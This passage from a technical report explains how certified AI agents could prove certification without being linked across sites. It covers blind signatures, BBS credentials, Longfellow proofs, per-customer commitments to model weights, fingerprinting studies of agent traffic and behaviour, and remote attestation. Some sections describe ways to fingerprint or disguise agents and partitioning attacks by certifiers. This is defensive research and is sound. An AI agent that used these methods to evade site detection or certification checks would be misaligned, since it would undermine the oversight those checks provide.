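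Batches resist colluding verifiers but give no protection against a colluding certifier. The certifier made every signature and can keep a list of who received which. If the shop passes on the signature it saw, the certifier can look it up and find the holder without breaking any cryptography. A user who relies on a batch must therefore trust the certifier either not to keep the list or not to share it.

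Batches can also fail if every certificate in a batch shows the same issue time to the second, because verifiers can match the times. The certifier therefore has to round them, perhaps to the week. An agent that makes 200 visits a day needs 1,400 certificates a week and has to track which ones it has used. When it runs out, it must either reuse a certificate or fetch one just before a visit. Slamanig warns that fetching right before use can drastically reduce the number of holders the user is hidden among, because the certifier's record of a request at 10:02 can be matched to the site's record of a visit at 10:02.

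### Pseudonyms that are fixed for each site

Some sites have good reason to recognise a returning visitor. The clinic, for example, may want to let the assistant change an appointment it made the day before. A per-site pseudonym allows this. The holder has a secret *k* inside its credential and computes *P* = F(*k*, *site*), where F is a function whose outputs look random to anyone without *k*. It then proves in zero knowledge that it computed *P* from the secret in a valid credential. The clinic sees the same *P* at every visit, while the shop sees a different value that nobody can link to the clinic's without *k*.

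For such pseudonyms, the linking game needs an extra rule that the referee's presentation must be for a site where neither holder has yet appeared. Otherwise, an adversary could ask for A's pseudonym at the clinic and look for it in the referee's presentation. The guarantee therefore covers only links between sites, and visits to the same site remain linked. If the user gives a real name at the clinic once, the clinic can attach it to every visit under that pseudonym, including earlier ones.

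Unlinkability depends on the choice of context as well as the mathematics. Slamanig's example is a pseudonym for the whole health domain, which would link a patient's actions at a clinic, a pharmacy and an insurer. If sites could choose the context, the shop and the clinic could both ask for the pseudonym for "health" and receive the same value. The agent's software should therefore take the context from the site's address unless the user agrees to a wider one.

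The certifier must not know *k*, or it could compute every holder's pseudonym at every site. Some issuing protocols let the holder put a secret into its credential without showing it to the certifier. Palakodety asks that a compromised identifier should not link to a person's future interactions. If a pseudonym leaks, the holder's future visits to that site can be linked because the holder keeps using it there, but the leak reveals nothing about visits to other sites. If *k* leaks, anyone who has it can compute the holder's past and future pseudonyms at every site.

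### How many holders could have made the presentation

An adversary who cannot win the game still knows that a presentation came from someone in the *anonymity set*, the holders who could have made it. The game involves only two holders, so a scheme can satisfy the definition while hiding a holder among just two candidates, as Slamanig points out.

Suppose certifiers have approved 1,000 agents, and a site asks each one to reveal its model family (5 possible values), its certifier (4), the month its certificate expires (12) and its risk tier (3). No single field identifies an agent, but together they have 5 × 4 × 12 × 3 = 720 possible combinations, or about 1.4 agents per combination. If the agents are spread over the combinations at random, a quarter of them have a unique combination, and 84% share theirs with at most two others. Two sites that both ask for these fields can match most agents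 almost as well as if each agent had shown both sites the same key.

Real agents would be spread unevenly, so those with common combinations would be harder to single out and the rest easier. If only 20 of the 1,000 agents are in the highest risk tier, those 20 are scattered over 240 combinations, and each has about a 92% chance of being the only one with its combination.

Bits are a convenient measure of this because each one halves the anonymity set. Singling out one agent among 1,000 takes about 10 bits. In the example, the expiry month gives 3.6 bits, the model family 2.3, the certifier 2 and the risk tier 1.6, for a total of 9.5. The expiry month is the most revealing and probably the least useful, since a site only needs to know that the certificate is still valid. If the agent proves validity instead of revealing the month, the average anonymity set grows from 1.4 agents to 17. If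 it also proves that its risk tier is acceptable without revealing the tier, the average grows to 50.

Hiding fields does not help when few holders meet the standard. If only five developers meet a standard for the most capable models, any proof of meeting it comes from one of those five, and a customer who knows that two of them do not sell in its country can narrow the source to three. The limit applies to whoever holds the certificate, which could be a developer or a single copy of an agent. If a certifier gives a separate credential to each copy of the five developers' agents, a site can tell that its visitor came from one of the five developers, but it may be unable to distinguish millions of copies from each other.

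Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that software makers could program clients to hold back a credential until enough other clients have the same kind. This protects early users but makes them wait. If the threshold were a hundred, clients would never release a credential that only five holders can have.

The anonymity set can also shrink over time if presentations are linked, as with a per-site pseudonym. Suppose half of the 1,000 agents are running at any moment, in no fixed pattern, and an observer such as their hosting company knows which ones. Each visit under the same pseudonym rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so ten visits typically leave one or two.

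### Links outside the proof

In the game, the adversary sees only presentations. The operator of a real site also knows where a connection came from, when it arrived and what the visitor did. Slamanig leaves network addresses out of the analysis by assuming an ideal anonymous network, and warns that real anonymous networks are harder to get right.

Account details are the most obvious way to link a user's visits. The shop needs a delivery address, the clinic a patient's name, and the benefit office both. If the three pool their records, they can match the user by these details, no matter how the agent proved its certification. Unlinkable presentations only prevent the certificate from adding another link, so they help most before the user has given any identifying details, such as when the agent compares meters at several shops, reads about treatments, or checks whether a benefit is worth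 applying for.

Network addresses can link these earlier visits too. An agent on a home computer shows every site the same address. An agent in a company's cloud may share addresses with other customers, which makes the agent harder for sites to recognise, but the company can see which sites it visits. Mayrhofer and colleagues route their presentations through Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers so that no single relay knows both ends of the connection. Transactions then take a few seconds, which is too slow for a busy ticket gate but acceptable for an agent filling in a form. They have formally verified their protocol's security goals but have left its privacy goals to future work.

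A site can use timing to link the issuance of a credential to its use. In the design of Schlesinger and colleagues, a visitor exchanges a certifier's endorsement for a credential from the site, then presents that credential on later visits. If a visitor takes unusually long to answer a request, the site can infer that the visitor had to obtain a credential first and is presenting the one the site just issued. A malicious site can slow down issuance to make the delay more noticeable. Visitors can reduce this risk by collecting credentials in advance and waiting before they use a new one.

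One-use credentials can also let a site link two sessions. The site can leave a presentation unfinished in one session and request another in a second session. If the second visitor cannot answer, it is probably the same holder, whose only credential is still in use in the first session.

A hostile certifier or verifier can also deliberately create small anonymity sets. For example, if a certifier used a different signing key for each holder, a proof that "key 417 signed my certificate" would identify the holder even if it leaked nothing else. The certifier could instead use ten keys to divide 1,000 holders into groups of 100, which would be harder to notice. Schlesinger and colleagues call this a *partitioning attack* and recommend that clients confirm that everyone sees the same configuration, for instance by comparing theirs with a public log. Software can also limit how often it accepts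 a new configuration, which weakens the attack but does not stop it.

Verifiers can get a similar result by asking different questions. The answer to "Does your certificate expire after June?" reveals at most one bit about an agent, but the answers to ten well-chosen questions in one session could single out one agent in 1,000. An agent should therefore answer only questions that the site has published for all its visitors.

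### What an eavesdropper can tell from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the content of an agent's packets but not their size and timing. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, measured how much someone watching the connection between a user and a language model could learn from this information. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models, 100 times each, and recorded only the size, direction and timing of the packets. A classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. It identified which of six kinds of task the prompt belonged to, such as summarising or writing code, with 76.7% accuracy. For teams of agents, it identified which of ten kinds of task they were doing with up to 90.7% accuracy.

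These figures are probably higher than an eavesdropper would achieve on the open internet. The researchers used open models that they had downloaded, and the classifier only had to pick which of the ten had produced each recording. On busy servers with thousands of users, the timing would be less regular, and some traffic would come from models the classifier wasn't trained on.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, studied encrypted traffic between users and agents. Their classifier distinguished 50 agents with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its answers that are right. Median scores stayed above 0.80 when the traffic also included agents the classifier had not been trained on.

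They then used the list of agents a person uses to guess which of 12 broad occupational groups the person belongs to. The right group was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time for simulated users in occupations that use language models heavily, 58.9% for simulated users in all occupations, and 69.1% with the stated preferences of 49 real people. Three guesses would be right 25% of the time if the groups were equally common. An unlinkable certificate doesn't stop this attack, which requires someone who can follow one person's traffic for a long time, such as an internet provider.

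Sometimes the content itself leaks. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites work by Weiss and colleagues, who used the lengths of the word fragments in streamed replies to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

### What a website can tell from behaviour

Websites can collect more information than eavesdroppers, because they can record every click. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a test site and sent six agent products through it 30 times each, along with 30 people and three conventional web crawlers. They trained a separate classifier on each kind of evidence. The classifiers identified the visitor with 85.7% accuracy from the timing of requests, 76.7% from the set-up of the encrypted connection, and 82.0% from the request headers. The classifier trained on behaviour on the page, such as mouse movements and keystrokes, identified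 the six agents and the people with 100% accuracy.

The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI looked almost identical at the network level, and the classifier never correctly identified Google's agent from its connection or headers alone. It could identify the agents from their mouse movements and keystrokes.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran a larger experiment in which seven agents, with 1,000 runs each, and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test site. They also found that behaviour separated visitors better than browser details, which several agents shared. Some agents pasted text while others typed it, some repeatedly deleted and retyped it, and some clicked buttons without moving the mouse across the page. The resulting classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection detected one.

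An agent's behaviour on a website can reveal which model it uses. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models carry out tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon with the same *harness*, the software that shows a model the page and carries out its clicks. A classifier then identified the model from the clicks and their timing, with F1 scores from 45% to 96% depending on the model and the set of tasks. Guessing would give about 7%. Short visits revealed much less than long ones. Averaged over the task sets, the score was 27% after ten actions, 56% after fifty and 75% for complete visits.

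When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier on one harness and tested it on another, it did little better than chance. Training on both harnesses brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. A site could therefore keep up with new agents only by collecting examples of each combination of model and harness.

Disguises lowered the classifier's score only until it was retrained. Random delays between actions cut the score sharply, but it largely recovered after training on delayed visits. Telling every model to follow the same browsing procedure cut the score on one shopping task from 0.917 to 0.443, and retraining raised it to 0.955. Kang and colleagues did not test deliberate evasion, but they judge that the set-up of the encrypted connection would take the most effort to fake, because it means modifying the browser itself.

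### From recognising a product to recognising a holder

These experiments identify a product or a model, and none of them tried to tell apart two people's copies of the same agent. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would treat two identical systems as one. Users of a popular service can therefore hide among its other customers, but a home-made agent may behave unlike any other, in which case its behaviour identifies the user as surely as a fixed key would.

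An agent's behaviour can reveal what its certificate hides. In the example of the 1,000 agents, withholding the model family keeps 2.3 bits of identifying information from the site, but the site recovers them if it can infer the family from the agent's clicks. An agent that learned to write from its user's old emails may also repeat the phrases that made those emails recognisable.

Human habits can be very distinctive. Kang and colleagues cite a study by Crichton and colleagues of 150,000 people over two years, which found that people lose 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a new browsing session. An agent may hide how its user scrolls and types, but it still visits the sites that the user cares about.

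The model's outputs are a greater risk than the traffic for the developer that supplies the same model to an insurer and two rival banks. Lugoloobi and colleagues cite LLMmap, a tool that sends carefully chosen questions to an application and identifies the underlying model from the replies. Its accuracy is over 95% across 42 model versions. One bank could question its rival's public chatbot this way and discover that both had bought the same model, without seeing a certificate.

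## How one certificate is shown many times without being recognised

A certifier that issues batches of one-use certificates can still help verifiers link visits, because it can look up who received which signature. In 1982 the cryptographer David Chaum described a way to sign something without seeing it, which prevents the certifier from matching signatures to recipients.

### A signature on an unseen number

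Chaum's method builds on RSA, a signature scheme in which every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a public number *n*. The signer raises a message to a secret power *d*. Raising the result to a public power *e* gives the message back, so anyone can check the signature. Real keys use an *n* of 2,048 bits or more, but with *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7 the whole exchange fits on a few lines:

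1. The holder wants a signature on the message 4. It picks a secret random number, the blinding factor, here 2, and sends the certifier 4 × 2³ = 32.
2. The certifier signs 32. Since 32 is one less than 33, it behaves like −1, and −1 to the seventh power is −1 again. The certifier returns 32.
3. The holder divides by the blinding factor and gets 32 ÷ 2 = 16.
4. A verifier who receives 4 and 16 computes 16³ = 4,096, which is 124 × 33 + 4. The remainder is 4, so the signature is valid.

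The division in the third step works because the certifier's power of 7 turns the factor 2³ back into a plain 2.

The certifier has seen 32 but neither 4 nor 16. Suppose that on the same day it signed 19 for another holder, and that a site later sends it the pair 4 and 16 to ask whose it is. The pair fits the first holder, with a blinding factor of 2. It also fits the second, because 4 × 7³ = 1,372 = 41 × 33 + 19, so a blinding factor of 7 would have turned 4 into 19. Both factors were equally likely to be chosen, so the certifier cannot tell which holder the pair belongs to, and more computing power would not help.

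In practice, the holder invents a long random string, which serves as a serial number, and derives the message from it. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) puts the traffic for each signature at 256 bytes in each direction. The agent in the earlier example, making 200 visits a day, would need about 700 kilobytes a week. Apple and Google have used blind RSA signatures in their services for hiding users' network addresses, according to Orrù's *Revisiting Keyed-Verification Anonymous Credentials* (2024).

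The token works only once. If the agent showed 4 and 16 to both the shop and the clinic, they could match the numbers as easily as they matched its old public key. A site also has to refuse any serial number it has seen before, because a token is easy to copy. And because the certifier signs blindly, it cannot vouch for anything written inside the message, such as an expiry date. It has to use a separate key for each standard and period, so that a site can tell both from the key.

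### Randomising the signature itself

In 1985, Chaum also proposed a credential that its owner could use repeatedly under unconnected names. Practical versions came later, from Stefan Brands in the 1990s and from Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya in 2001. In Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's approach, as Orrù explains it, the certifier signs a commitment to the holder's attributes (the fields of the certificate), using a type of signature designed for efficient zero-knowledge proofs. The holder then proves that it knows such a signature without showing it.

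The version with the most momentum today is BBS, named after Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham. It uses points on an elliptic curve, which one can add together and multiply by whole numbers, although nobody knows a practical way to work back from a multiple to the multiplier. Tessaro (2026), in *A Tale of BBS Credentials*, gives the signature as follows. The public parameters include fixed points *G*, *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on. To sign attributes *a*₁, *a*₂, …, a certifier with secret key *x* picks a random number *e* and computes

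*A* = (*G* + *a*₁*H*₁ + *a*₂*H*₂ + …) / (*x* − *e*)

The signature is the pair *A* and *e*, which takes up 80 bytes.

Ordinary numbers can stand in for the points if we keep only the remainder after dividing each result by 101. This version has no security, because anyone can divide numbers. Let *G* = 1 and *H*₁ = 10, and let the only attribute be 7, so the bracket is 1 + 7 × 10 = 71. With *x* = 30 and *e* = 13, *A* has to satisfy 17 × *A* = 71. This gives *A* = 22, since 17 × 22 = 374 = 3 × 101 + 71.

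For each presentation the holder picks a fresh random number *r* and computes two values:

- the randomised signature, *r* × *A*
- its partner, *r* × (*G* + *a*₁*H*₁ + *e* × *A*)

For the shop, with *r* = 3, the two numbers are 66 and 61. For the clinic, with *r* = 5, they are 9 and 68. In both pairs the second number is 30 times the first, modulo 101, and 30 is the certifier's secret key. The holder can produce the second number without knowing that key. A verifier can confirm the relation from the public key alone, using a pairing, an operation on curve points that checks whether two multipliers are equal without revealing them.

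The pairs cannot be linked because every credential signed under this key produces pairs of the same form. Since *r* is random, the first number is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, whoever the holder is, and it determines the second. The shop and the clinic therefore learn nothing about the holder by comparing 66 and 61 with 9 and 68, and the certifier's list of signatures does not help it either.

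A pair alone is weak evidence, though, since anyone who has seen one can multiply both numbers by 2 and get another. The holder must also prove that it knows the attributes, *e* and *r* behind the pair. It does so with a proof of a kind that Claus Schnorr invented. To prove knowledge of a secret number *s* behind a public point *S* = *sG*, the holder does the following:

1. It picks a random number *k* and computes *K* = *kG*.
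2. It hashes *K*, the statement and a random number from the site to get a challenge *c*.
3. It sends *K* and the response *z* = *k* + *cs*.

The site checks that *zG* = *K* + *cS*. The response *z* reveals nothing about *s*, because *k* is random and the holder uses it in only one proof. The holder hashes in the site's own random number, so the clinic cannot replay the proof at the shop. If one secret appears in two equations, the holder can prove that it is the same secret by using the same *k* and response in both.

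BBS supports selective disclosure. *Blind BBS Signatures* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) specifies an extension that also lets the certifier sign an attribute without seeing it. The holder can use that attribute as the secret behind its per-site pseudonyms. These pseudonyms are optional in *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026), and presentations without them stay unlinkable.

The two 2004 papers that introduced BBS did not prove it secure, and the standards effort began with a longer variant, BBS+. After Tessaro and Chenzhi Zhu proved BBS itself secure in 2023, the draft standard switched to it. Issuing many credentials under one key weakens the key slightly. An attacker who collects *q* signatures needs about √(*p*/*q*) steps to recover the key, where *p* is about 2²⁵⁵ for the usual curve. After a trillion signatures, that is still more than 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Presenting a credential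 does not add to *q*.

### Credentials that only the certifier's key can check

The pairing is unnecessary if the certifier and the verifier are the same party. Melissa Chase, Sarah Meiklejohn and Greg Zaverucha pointed out in 2014 that the certifier can then use a message authentication code, a tag that one secret key both makes and checks. In their scheme the tag is a random point *U* together with *V* = (*x*₀ + *x*₁*a*₁ + …)*U*, where the *x* values form the secret key and the *a* values are the attributes. The holder disguises the tag by multiplying both points by the same random number, commits to the hidden attributes and proves that the commitments match the tag. The scheme runs on smaller and faster curves than BBS does. Orrù calls such codes one of the most efficient and widespread approaches, and lists Tor and Signal, which uses them for private group chats, among the users.

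The drawback is that whoever can check a credential can also create one. If the shop, the clinic and the benefit office all held the key, each could certify any agent, and none would have reason to trust the others' certificates. Cloudflare gives the example that only sites behind Cloudflare could accept credentials it issued. This works for a network that admits visitors to its own customers' sites, or for a regulator that tests models and later checks their credentials itself, but not for a safety certificate meant for the whole web.

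In a recent compromise, the holder collects helper proofs from the certifier in advance, so that any verifier can check a presentation without computing a pairing. The certifier makes these proofs without learning which presentation they will be used in. But the holder has to go back for more, which involves some of the same work as managing one-use certificates.

### Proofs over ordinary signatures

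All of these schemes require the certifier to adopt a new kind of signature. ISRG, a non-profit that has written its own version of Google's Longfellow system, argues that this is a serious obstacle for identity documents. Government bodies have not approved the signatures that suit zero-knowledge proofs best, and replacing every licence and passport would take years.

Longfellow works with existing certificates. The holder writes the check that a verifier would have carried out, including the ordinary signature check, as a circuit of additions and multiplications. It then proves that the circuit accepts its certificate without revealing the certificate. Frigo and shelat (2026), in *Longfellow ZK*, describe the proof in three stages. The holder first commits to the certificate and some random padding. It then runs an older kind of interactive proof about the circuit, using the padding to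 disguise its messages. Finally, it proves that the undisguised messages would have convinced a verifier. The method needs no setup with secret numbers and relies only on a hash function for which nobody can find collisions.

An AI certifier could therefore go on signing plain certificates with ECDSA, the most common elliptic-curve signature, and the holder could hide them without the certifier's cooperation. But the circuit has to be correct, and all holders have to use the same one, since an unusual circuit would identify its user.

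Experts describe Longfellow's speed differently, but they are describing different tasks. Tessaro sums it up as flexible but slow and complex, next to the lightweight BBS. Two months later, *libZK* (Frigo, shelat and colleagues, 2026) reported 16.7 milliseconds to prove knowledge of one ECDSA signature and 10.3 to check the proof, on an Apple M4 processor, and described this as close to the time for BBS. Checking a signature is only one part of checking a certificate, because the circuit also has to hash the document and read the dates. The 2024 paper that introduced Longfellow reported 1.17 seconds to prove possession of a whole mobile driving licence on a Pixel 6 phone, and 0.68 seconds to check it. Frigo and colleagues have since made the scheme over 20% faster. A second per new site is tolerable for an agent that opens a page every few seconds, but 0.68 seconds per check would be a heavy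 load for a site that checks thousands of visitors a second.

### Sizes, speeds and standards

The sizes below for keyed-verification credentials come from Orrù and assume a 256-bit curve. The BBS sizes follow from the list of proof components in *BBS Core, Pseudonyms & Blind BBS* (Bernstein, Kalos and colleagues, 2026). Longfellow's proofs are much longer than the others, and their length grows roughly with the square root of the statement's size.

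| Method | One presentation | Speed | Who can check it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA token | 288 bytes, once only | One RSA check | Anyone | Finished internet standard |
| BBS | 272 bytes, plus 32 per hidden attribute | Milliseconds | Anyone | Draft, tenth revision |
| Keyed verification | 224 bytes with one hidden attribute, 352 or 608 with five | No pairing needed | Parties with the certifier's secret key | Working-group draft |
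| Longfellow | Much longer | 17 ms to prove one signature on a laptop, about a second for a whole document on a phone | Anyone | Individual draft |

None of the three reusable kinds has a finished internet standard. *The BBS Signature Scheme*, by Looker, Kalos and colleagues, is the current BBS text and dates from January 2026. In July its editors were still asking whether to request another review by the Internet Research Task Force's expert panel. Tessaro lists two ISO standards and a W3C format that cover BBS, and BBS is also under consideration in the technical specifications for the European Union's identity wallet. The leading text for keyed verification is the IETF's *ARC Cryptography* (2026), whose scheme also limits how often a holder can use a credential.

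Longfellow has no formal standing at the IETF. Minutes of a November meeting (IETF, 2025) record a proposal to set it aside until an internet protocol explicitly required it. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), an early draft, has since emerged as a candidate. It uses Longfellow to let visitors prove that they hold an existing credential. Adoption is further along. Longfellow has two compatible implementations, several European wallets are integrating it, and the plans for the EU's age-verification app include it as an experimental feature.

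### A fresh commitment for every customer

Each of these methods would let the personal assistant prove to the shop and the clinic that it has some valid certificate. The developer that supplies an insurer and two rival banks must also prove that the certified model produced each answer. If those proofs all refer to the signed commitment, the customers can use it to link them.

The developer therefore needs a different commitment to the same weights for each customer. A Pedersen commitment allows this by combining a secret *m* with a random number *s* to give *mG* + *sH*, where nobody knows what multiple of *G* the point *H* is. As a small example, take *G* = 1 and *H* = 10, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. The secret 7 then becomes 37 if *s* = 3 and 87 if *s* = 8. The value 37 could also come from the secret 17 with *s* = 2, or from any other secret with a suitable *s*,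 so it reveals nothing about the secret.

The full sequence would run like this:

1. The developer passes the certifier's test by commit-sample-prove, and the certifier signs a record that contains the commitment, the name of the standard and an expiry date. Only the developer and the certifier see this record.
2. For each customer, the developer makes a fresh commitment to the same weights.
3. The developer sends the customer the fresh commitment with a zero-knowledge proof of two facts. The developer has an unexpired record for this standard from this certifier, and the fresh commitment hides the same weights as the one in the record.
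4. With each answer, the developer proves that the model inside the customer's commitment produced it from the customer's question.

The insurer keeps its commitment and can check a year of answers against it. The insurer and the banks cannot link their proofs by comparing commitments, since each of them has an unrelated string. The certifier knows the original commitment but cannot match the strings either, because it does not know the random numbers used to make the fresh commitments.

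No one seems to have built a system that joins proofs about a model's behaviour to the signing and showing of a credential. Proof systems for language models such as zkLLM and Sable cover only the first part, and the credential drafts cover only the second. The nearest building block comes from identity wallets. Bernstein and colleagues describe a mode of BBS called committed disclosure, in which the verifier receives a fresh Pedersen commitment to a signed attribute. That commitment can then be the input to other proofs, for instance that a date lies in a given range. *JWP-BBS* (Bormann, 2026) builds a credential format around the same idea.

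Those commitments hide short values, but a model's weights are billions of numbers. A developer could sign a hash of the weights as an attribute and refresh the commitment to the hash, but it would then have to prove to each customer that the hidden hash belongs to the weights in use. Making a new commitment to all the weights is also slow. zkLLM took 986 seconds to do this for a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, new commitments for three customers would take the developer under an hour of computing, but an agent that visits 200 sites a day would need about 55 hours of computing for each day's visits.

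A suitable commitment format would avoid most of this work. If the commitment to the weights has the Pedersen form, with one point for each weight plus a random multiple of *H*, the developer can refresh it by adding another multiple of *H*. This takes a single operation, whatever the size of the model. The developer must then prove that the new commitment differs from the signed one only by a multiple of *H*, without showing the signed one. This proof would cover a signature, a hash and a multiplication on the curve. Frigo and colleagues measured a proof with a similar mixture of operations, which shows knowledge of the private key behind a Bitcoin address. It took 87 milliseconds to make and 59 to check. With their 17 milliseconds for the signature, refreshing would take around a tenth of a second in total, if the extrapolation holds.

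Even then, a verifier has to know which computation the developer is proving. In most systems that includes the number and size of the model's layers, so the commitment hides only which model with those layers the developer is using. Proving each answer is also as slow as before, though a site that asks only for the certificate needs neither those proofs nor a commitment.

### What a mathematical break would destroy

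All of these schemes rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently on today's computers. A large quantum computer would solve some of them, but the schemes would not lose all their properties at once.

With the small RSA key, anyone who factors 33 into 3 × 11 can calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and find that the secret power is 7, because 7 times the public power, 3, is one more than 20. They can then sign whatever they like, so the certifier no longer controls who has a token. But past visits remain as unlinkable as before, because 4 and 16 in the certifier's log still fit both 32 and 19.

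The same holds for BBS. In the version with ordinary numbers, anyone can divide, so a site can recover the certifier's key, 30, from 66 and 61, but it still learns nothing about which holder sent them. Tessaro states that BBS is not secure against quantum computers, but that many protocols built on it have unconditional privacy. A quantum computer in 2040 could forge new presentations, but it could not link those that a data broker had recorded in 2026.

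Some designs give away this protection:

- Per-site pseudonyms in BBS are multiples of a point derived from the site's name. If the secret is 6, and the shop's point is 10 and the clinic's 25, the pseudonyms are 60 and 49. Someone who can divide gets 6 from the shop's records and can then find the matching 49 at the clinic. The presentations themselves are unlinkable for ever, but the pseudonyms are so only until someone breaks the curve.
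- In the original scheme of Chase, Meiklejohn and Zaverucha, and in the version that Signal uses, anonymity itself depends on a hard problem. Orrù's variant of the scheme makes it unconditional, and it takes less traffic to issue.
- Refreshed Pedersen commitments go on hiding the model, but no longer tie the developer to it. A developer who could divide would be free to claim that 37 had always contained 17, and to substitute an uncertified model.

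According to the IETF minutes, Longfellow's proofs would remain secure against quantum computers, and they can be made so that even unlimited computing power does not reveal which of several possible credentials a proof is based on. But if the credential has an ECDSA signature, an attacker with a quantum computer could forge that signature and then make a valid proof about it.

Unlinkability also makes forgery harder to notice. A certifier can detect a forged ordinary certificate because its serial number is missing from the register, but presentations of a forged BBS credential look exactly like everyone else's. With blind tokens, a certifier could at least compare the number it had signed with the number that sites accepted. That comparison doesn't work for reusable credentials. A regulator who archives proofs has a related problem. If the signature scheme were broken, the regulator could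 no longer tell genuine proofs from later forgeries unless a trusted timestamp showed that the genuine ones were older.

### The discoveries of November and December 2026

These questions became more urgent on 5 December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies named no algorithms, but said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

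The post-quantum standards exist to replace RSA and elliptic-curve schemes, so the statement suggests a weakness somewhere in that family, but it doesn't specify which scheme is weak or by how much. A certifier that uses blind RSA, BBS or ECDSA has to allow for its credentials becoming forgeable sooner than it planned. It has less reason to worry about the privacy of presentations already made. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that on 3 December NIST promised a quicker timetable for retiring the older algorithms but gave no dates.

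Five days earlier, Anthropic had separately announced papers on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature. thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes the company's statement that its new quantum algorithm beats earlier methods only for keys much larger than those in use, and is far slower than known attacks at real key sizes. Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* adds that Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in this mathematics over the long run, but that several cryptographers still advised organisations to continue switching to post-quantum cryptography.

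This strengthens the case that Frigo and colleagues made in July, when they told standards writers that deploying new elliptic-curve cryptography in 2026 "is not responsible". A reasonable defence of BBS is that its privacy is permanent and that a certifier can limit the damage from forgery with short expiry dates and a quick change of keys. But a certifier that adopts BBS now may have to abandon it within a few years. With Longfellow, it could change the signature scheme and keep the proof system. That change is due sooner than Longfellow's designers may have hoped. According to thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they are moving away from P-256, the curve used in the ECDSA credentials that Longfellow handles best.

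Moving to ML-DSA slows the proofs down. Frigo and colleagues measured 858 milliseconds to prove knowledge of one ML-DSA signature, about 51 times the 16.7 milliseconds for ECDSA on the same processor. A certifier could sign each certificate with both schemes and have the holder prove both signatures. A forger would then have to break both lattice and elliptic-curve cryptography, and proving the ECDSA signature as well would add only about 2% to the proving time.

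## Hardware attestation and anonymous device signatures

The credentials in the last section let an agent prove that a certifier approved a holder. They do not show that the software making the proof is the software the certifier tested, so an operator could pass the audit with one agent and load the credential into another. A chip can supply the missing evidence through remote attestation, a signed report of the software a computer is running. But the simplest way to sign these reports also identifies the computer, and chip makers have been looking for ways to avoid this since the early 2000s.

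### How a chip reports on its software

Suppose the personal assistant runs on a rented cloud server, and the certifier wants to confirm that the server has loaded the version it tested:

1. While the server loads the agent into an enclave, the chip hashes the software. This hash is the *measurement*.
2. The software generates a key pair inside the enclave.
3. The certifier sends a fresh random number, called the challenge.
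4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, the challenge and a hash of the new public key.
5. The certifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the version it tested. If they match, it can encrypt secrets to the new key, and only the software in the enclave can read them.

The challenge stops the operator from replaying an old report. AMD, which builds this function into its server processors, assumes in its slides that a cloud provider may misconfigure the machine or launch the software incorrectly. The customer relies on the provider only to keep the machine running, and uses the report to decide whether to trust the software with secrets.

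The verifier must also know that a genuine chip signed the report. The manufacturer therefore puts a private key in each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The verifier follows the chain of certificates up to a key the manufacturer has published.

### Three early answers to the linking problem

If each chip has its own key, every report from one machine can be traced to the same certificate. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) describes this problem for the trusted platform module (TPM), a standard security chip for computers. Each TPM has a certified *endorsement key*, and if a user signed with it, all of their transactions would be linkable. The endorsement key belongs to the hardware, so the user could not replace it, unlike the key in the assistant's ordinary certificate.

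The manufacturer could instead put the same private key in every chip. Reports from different chips would then be indistinguishable, but an attacker who extracted the key from a single chip and published it would make every genuine chip indistinguishable from a fake.

The industry group behind the TPM first chose a trusted intermediary, the *privacy authority*, which knows the endorsement keys of all valid chips. For each verifier, the chip generates a fresh key and sends it to the authority, authenticated with the endorsement key. The authority certifies the fresh key, and the verifier sees only the certified key. If someone extracts and publishes a chip's endorsement key, the authority can remove it from its list of valid keys. It can also refuse a chip that requests suspiciously many certificates.

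Camenisch objects that this authority must take part in every transaction, so it must always be online yet be as secure as a certifier that normally works offline. It also knows which chip received each fresh key. If it colludes with a verifier, or its records leak, the verifier can identify the chip. Batches of one-use certificates have the same weakness.

### Direct Anonymous Attestation

In 2004 Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen proposed Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), which removes the go-between. Version 1.2 of the TPM standard adopted it. The chip obtains a reusable Camenisch-Lysyanskaya anonymous credential, and its signatures then show that they come from a genuine chip without revealing which one.

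The chip joins once:

1. It picks a secret number *f*, which never leaves it, and sends the certifier a commitment to *f*.
2. The certifier encrypts a random number under the chip's endorsement key. The chip decrypts it and returns a hash of that number together with the commitment. Only the chip with that endorsement key could do this, so the certifier knows that the commitment came from genuine hardware.
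3. The certifier signs the committed secret without seeing it.

The certifier therefore learns which chip joined but cannot recognise its later signatures. To sign for a verifier:

1. The computer randomises the certifier's signature, so that nobody can match it to the original.
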